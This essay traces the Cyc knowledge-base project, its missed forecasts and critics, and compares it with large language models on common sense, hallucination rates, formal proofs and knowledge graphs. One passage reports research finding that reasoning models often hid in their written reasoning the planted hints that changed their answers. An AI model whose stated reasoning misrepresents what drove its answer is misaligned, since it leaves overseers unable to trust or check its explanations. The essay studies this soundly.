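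Lenat kept expecting that Cyc would soon know enough to help acquire more knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might conclude within five years. In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was moving toward the point where it could support learning and language understanding. In 2018 Peter Friedland, a veteran of the expert-systems company IntelliCorp, asked him about a tipping point at which Cyc would know enough to ask for more knowledge, as a person does. Lenat said they were at that stage and would be past it in less than five years. He also said that most of his staff had already moved from writing rules to helping Cyc understand what it read. There is no public sign that Cyc got past that stage before he died in 2023, or has since.

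Cyc took about 2,000 person-years to build and ended up with 24 to 30 million assertions, depending on the date and the count. At $200 million, that comes to $7 or $8 per assertion. The count is a poor measure of how much Cyc can do, and Lenat called it a red herring. For example, Cyc contains about a thousand occupations, and one rule that different occupations are normally separate replaces about a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons".

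### What customers did with Cyc

The WIRED profile *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that Goldman Sachs used Cyc for internal monitoring and that, according to a document leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA also used it. The Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for medical studies. According to MIT Technology Review, a doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was supposed to return suitable patients with its reasons for choosing them. Lucid, which sold Cyc's technology, had to add new medical knowledge first. At a festival in Austin in 2018, the consulting firm Accenture showed a Cyc program that recommended activities from a list of about 700. Visitors could cross out a reason they disagreed with and get a new justification.

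These reports are good evidence that organizations paid for Cyc, but weaker evidence that they needed its common sense. Lenat had hoped that a shared store of everyday knowledge would make new expert systems ten or even a hundred times cheaper to build. In 2018 he said a new customer usually needed 6 to 18 months of customization and development. Later applications for the same customer went much faster, but mainly because Cycorp had already modeled that company's databases and procedures. Makers of ordinary expert systems also saved time by reusing earlier work. None of these reports includes a fair test, which would compare the cost of the same application with and without Cyc's general knowledge.

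Cycorp is still the developer of Cyc in 2026. The latest listed stable release, version 6.1, dates from November 2017. By then, the company had turned mainly to health care, finance and energy because, Lenat said, that was where the money was. In 2017 it also withdrew OpenCyc, a free version with a small part of the knowledge base, leaving outsiders with even less to test.

### Was Cyc a failure?

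Liu gives the harshest verdict in *Cyc*, an essay based on archival research. It calls the project a "monument to logical AGI" and finds no evidence of general intelligence in it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the whole range of tasks people can. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the essay's summary, including its charge that Lenat kept predicting a breakthrough that never came. Liu is right if Cyc is judged by Lenat's own goal of a system that learns by reading. Because Cycorp was secretive, outsiders can't rule out unpublished successes, but after so many missed forecasts it was up to the company to show them.

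Cyc could easily have been tested publicly. In 2018 Lenat illustrated its rules with a sentence about a package that wouldn't fit in a suitcase because "it" was too big, and researchers were already using such sentences as a public test of common sense. Liu points out that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, and argues that its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other companies also sold.

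Gary Marcus regards Cyc as neither a success nor a failure. That is a fair judgment of whether the effort was worthwhile, because Lenat tried something that others had only talked about, and Cycorp supported itself for decades without outside investors. But it is too generous to the critical-mass hypothesis. Cyc grew to more than a million rules and then to more than 20 million, and the predicted change did not come. Someone could still say that the threshold is higher, but that claim can't be tested unless it specifies a number.

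Wolfram calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself, and thinks it showed that logic alone is not enough to capture the world. This conclusion suits him, since he has spent his career on a rival approach based on computation. But Cyc's history gives him some support, because the system became usable only when special-purpose programs took over the reasoning from the theorem prover. It supports him less on how to store knowledge, where the team needed more logic than they had started with.

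Lenat defended Cyc on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Douglas Lenat*, by arguing that common sense matters when something unexpected happens. A small set of rules may be enough for 99% of driving, he said, but in the other 1% a driver has to draw on general knowledge of the world. This is a good reason to want common sense in a machine, but to show that Cyc had it, Cycorp would have had to publish Cyc's results on strange cases that its staff had not prepared for. In 1995 Lenat had asked whether Cyc was necessary or whether something simpler would do. "Nobody knows," he wrote, adding that the question would be settled empirically.

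## Hand-written knowledge compared with large language models

People wrote Cyc's rules by hand, whereas a large language model acquires its knowledge during training, when a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. If you tell the model that Ann is Tom's mother and ask which of them is older, it will answer correctly, but it contains no sentence about mothers and children that anyone could read or correct.

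*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, presents this contrast in a table. According to the table, twentieth-century AI relied on rules that people formulated, heuristic search and government money, while today's AI relies on systems that train themselves on masses of data, statistical prediction and investors' money. Cyc doesn't quite fit the earlier description, since companies paid for most of its first ten years. The column concludes that Cyc "served mostly to highlight the limitations of symbolic AI".

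### What Brock asked in 2018

Brock does not seem to have published a comparison of Cyc with large language models. His essay *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* comes closest, arguing that people working on AI now have much to learn from how earlier researchers dealt with "intelligibility and instrumentality", which presumably means how far people can understand a system and how far it is simply a useful tool. Someone could hold this view and still think Cyc's method was wrong.

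Brock also raised the subject in the last session of the 2018 pioneers' meeting. According to the Computer History Museum transcript, he asked when symbolic or statistical methods had started to reach algorithmic trading. Peter Friedland suggested the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, which another speaker dated to 1988. Brock asked whether the fund's approach had been symbolic, like an expert system. Feigenbaum said no, but added that he didn't know enough to confirm or deny what the fund had done. Friedland rephrased the question, asking when people had really begun to combine the two kinds of method, and Grad moved on to handwriting recognition. Lenat was listed as a participant but did not speak in this session.

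Brad Allen, from the expert-systems company Inference, thought that symbolic methods were gradually returning to systems built on neural networks. Feigenbaum gave the example of Mobileye, which makes cameras for self-driving cars. Its chief executive had decided that cameras were not enough for safe driving and had 600 people writing rules. Friedland expected the "grand synthesis of AI" to come from combining symbolic methods with neural networks.

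Feigenbaum still thought that some tasks, such as constructing a scientific theory or writing a novel, were purely symbolic. Language models now write fiction and prove theorems, which counts strongly against his view. Paul McJones passed on a remark from someone in speech recognition that the more linguists the field fired in favor of machine learning, the better its results became. That remark better matched what happened over the next few years.

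### The museum's trial of machine learning

The Computer History Museum later tried commercial machine learning on its own collection, including oral histories about AI. The museum reports in an essay about the trial that a federal agency gave it $50,000 to build a prototype search portal. Microsoft's software transcribed the recordings and extracted keywords, topics, names and the speakers' sentiments.

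The machine-made descriptions added little to an ordinary full-text search, because the software could seldom identify anything that was not in the text, except when it involved famous people. For example, it connected Steve Jobs with the National Medal of Technology and Innovation, which the text did not mention. The sentiment labels were mostly wrong, but nearly all the evaluators found the automatic transcripts useful. According to the essay, the transcripts could "unlock vast parts of the collection".

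The trial predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. Its software had roughly the weakness that Lenat complained of, since it could process what a speaker said but had little of a listener's background knowledge. A current language model can describe an interview in terms that nobody in it used. The trial did not involve Cyc, and the essay gives no opinion of it.

### Sixteen requirements for a trustworthy AI

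Lenat made his own comparison in the last year of his life, in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). He and Marcus argued that language models learn to produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. They described a doctor who asked ChatGPT for a source and got a nonexistent article, credited to a real journal and to people who had published in it. They also got contradictory answers from ChatGPT, first that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

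They listed 16 things a general AI should be able to do if people are to trust it where mistakes are costly:

- **Reasoning:** deduction, induction, analogy, and inference to the best explanation.
- **Fine distinctions of meaning:** "every Swede has a king" means one king for everyone, while "every Swede has a mother" does not mean one mother. It should also follow statements about what one person hopes another believes.
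- **Change and disagreement:** revising conclusions when new facts arrive, weighing arguments on both sides, and keeping track of the context in which something is true.
- **Knowledge of itself and others:** explaining its answers down to their sources, judging what the other person already knows, and knowing the limits of its own knowledge.
- **Practical demands:** explicit ethical principles, enough speed, enough command of language and the physical world, and broad knowledge.

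They say Cyc has engineering solutions for managing all of these, though they describe only some in detail. Cyc can list every rule and source behind an argument. CycL can keep the two Swedish sentences apart and express beliefs about beliefs. When arguments conflict, Cyc prefers the more specific one. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc would conclude that Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, speaks Basque.

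Lenat and Marcus offer this only as an illustration, but most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. A program with that rule would probably be wrong about Fred and could still explain its reasoning perfectly. None of the 16 items requires a system to be right a certain proportion of the time, which is an odd omission from a definition of trustworthiness. Several items, including contexts, default rules and arguments for and against, closely match features that Lenat had spent decades building, so it is not surprising that Cyc does well on them.

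The paper has no experiment that compares Cyc with a language model on the same questions. It does report that Cyc often knew too little, was often too slow for conversation, and understood and wrote English less well than ChatGPT. Cyc therefore failed three of the paper's own requirements.

### How the two could work together

Lenat and Marcus concluded in a joint paper that a trustworthy general AI would need both hand-written knowledge and large language models. They proposed using each to make up for what the other lacks. After Lenat's death, Marcus wrote that Cyc would not be a "drop-in replacement" for language models.

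Cyc could check a language model's answers and challenge those it had arguments against. It could also produce millions or billions of commonplace statements for training future models. This would be useful because Cyc can derive far more than anyone typed in. For example, it can infer how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, which probably nobody has ever written down.

A language model could in turn help with Cyc's biggest expense, getting knowledge into CycL. The Cyc team asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result amazed them at first, but then they noticed that it made the date the thing that touched the object and left out the "you" in the question. They still thought it might be easier for Cyc to repair such a translation than to start from the English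 alone.

The most concrete example came from a project with the Cleveland Clinic on genetics and disease. Statistical analysis found many links between mutations and illnesses, but they were extremely noisy. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and several later steps to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the records. Cyc could find an explanation for a suspected link much faster than it could generate links unaided. The paper doesn't report how many of the explanations were right. The statistics did not come from a language model.

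The argument for adding something like Cyc to a language model depends on the claims that common sense can't be learned from text, that learned systems can't be trusted, and that reasoning should be open to inspection. Later evidence supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

### Can a program learn common sense from text?

Lenat had long argued that a program cannot learn by reading what people seldom write down. The 2023 paper illustrates this with the question of whether people believe that cats can breathe. A web search finds plenty about cats and breathing but no answer to that question, because everyone takes the answer for granted.

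A language model can learn some common-sense knowledge from text even though people rarely state it outright. In two of the paper's example sentences, someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" or "while its roof was still wet". Few people write that barns have roofs and lack heads, but they write a great deal about barn roofs and horses' heads, and a model gets better at predicting such text by picking up the difference.

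Kocijan and colleagues, including Marcus, reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that systems based on language models had scored above 90% by 2019 on the public test that uses such sentences. Scores that high make the test of little use for comparing today's much stronger models. They are also strong evidence against Lenat's claim in its original form, because the systems achieved them without anyone typing in a million rules.

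A high score on short sentences does not establish good judgment in unfamiliar situations. The Communications of the ACM column tested ChatGPT on six versions of a well-known game-show puzzle. In the original puzzle, a contestant should switch doors after the host reveals a goat. Each version changed a word or two so that switching would not help, but ChatGPT recommended switching in all six, including one where the host had already revealed the car. Familiar wording could thus mislead a model of that period, but these answers and the mistake about Romeo provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

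### How often models guess

Current models still make things up, some far more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model fails to answer correctly, measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published in October, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

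These rates give wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model answered 60 questions out of 100 correctly and had a guessing rate of 59%, it would give about 24 wrong answers and decline the other 16. At a rate of 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers. A model can also get a low rate by declining whenever an answer is uncertain, so the rate does not measure the model's knowledge.

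The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with the view that learned systems are bound to confabulate. Lenat and Marcus were right that a model needs a realistic estimate of the limits of its knowledge, but a learned model can evidently acquire much of that. One of the strongest models in the world had the 59% figure, so greater ability does not automatically make a model cautious in this way. Anyone relying on a model for medical or legal facts still has good reason to check them.

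Cyc has an advantage here in principle, because it can leave a question unanswered when it finds no argument for an answer. But its rules have exceptions and may be wrong, and Cycorp published no error rate to compare with these figures.

### Is the stated reasoning the real reasoning?

Lenat and Marcus's strongest argument is their call for reasoning that people can inspect. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the kind of explanation Cyc gives. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this written reasoning shows how the models reach their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

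In the remaining cases, someone reading the reasoning would have missed what changed the answer. These models date from early 2025, and later ones may do better. But the problem comes from how such models work, because anything in the weights or the prompt can influence the answer, not only the written reasoning. In Cyc, the listed steps are the ones that produced the conclusion.

Reasons matter more when there is no other way to check an answer. At the 2018 meeting, Denny Brown of the expert-systems company Teknowledge described people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. They are very good at it but can't explain how they do it, so they train newcomers by telling them whether each guess was right. A hatchery can trust the sorters on their record, but a patient choosing between treatments needs reasons more, because the patient can't wait to see which guesses were right.

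### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematicians and software developers can now avoid the problem by having a language model write a proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean. The checker tests every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails, so nobody has to trust the model or know how it found the proof.

The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, about 45% of them with code for such a check. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries.

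Like Cyc, Lean uses explicit statements in a formal language, and a person can trace its conclusions back to their premises. Lean also has a large store of hand-written knowledge, a free library of mathematics to which hundreds of volunteers have contributed.

Cyc's inference engine had to find its arguments itself, and its general theorem prover was too slow at this. When a language model is used with Lean, the model does most of the searching by learned guesswork, and Lean only has to check the result, which is far easier.

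The premises are different too, because mathematicians can state their axioms exactly and nobody has managed that for everyday life. Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could use six rules to conclude that a person watching their daughter's first step is smiling. The rules include that people love their children and that people smile when something makes them happy. These rules have exceptions, so the result is a good argument rather than a proof. A checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from the rules, but not that this particular parent was smiling.

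### Language models with hand-written knowledge

Some systems combine a language model with a knowledge base, and a few studies have measured the gain. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, had GPT-4 answer business questions from an insurance database. It got 16% right when it queried the database directly and 54% when it used a knowledge graph, a network of facts with labelled links. They then added a program that checked each query against formal definitions of the concepts in the database and sent any errors back to GPT-4 to repair, which raised accuracy to 72%. The system answered "I don't know" to another 8% of the questions and got the remaining 20% wrong.

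This is close to what Lenat and Marcus had in mind, and the improvement is large. However, the authors worked for a company that sells knowledge graphs. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a stronger model would probably gain less because it would make fewer mistakes to begin with.

The hand-written part also held facts about insurance rather than common sense. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) similarly observes that commercially important knowledge graphs, such as Google's, mostly record relationships among real-world entities and leave out everyday knowledge. In these combinations, the language model supplies the general background and people write down the specialist knowledge, much as they did for expert systems. Lenat had expected that people would have to write the general background.

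Some researchers still want an explicit reasoner for common sense as well. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adds two requirements to Lenat and Marcus's list of 16 and agrees that language models remain unreliable. But it does not adopt Cyc, which it describes as proprietary and complex. It suggests that Cyc's ideas never spread through AI research, possibly because the system is closed.
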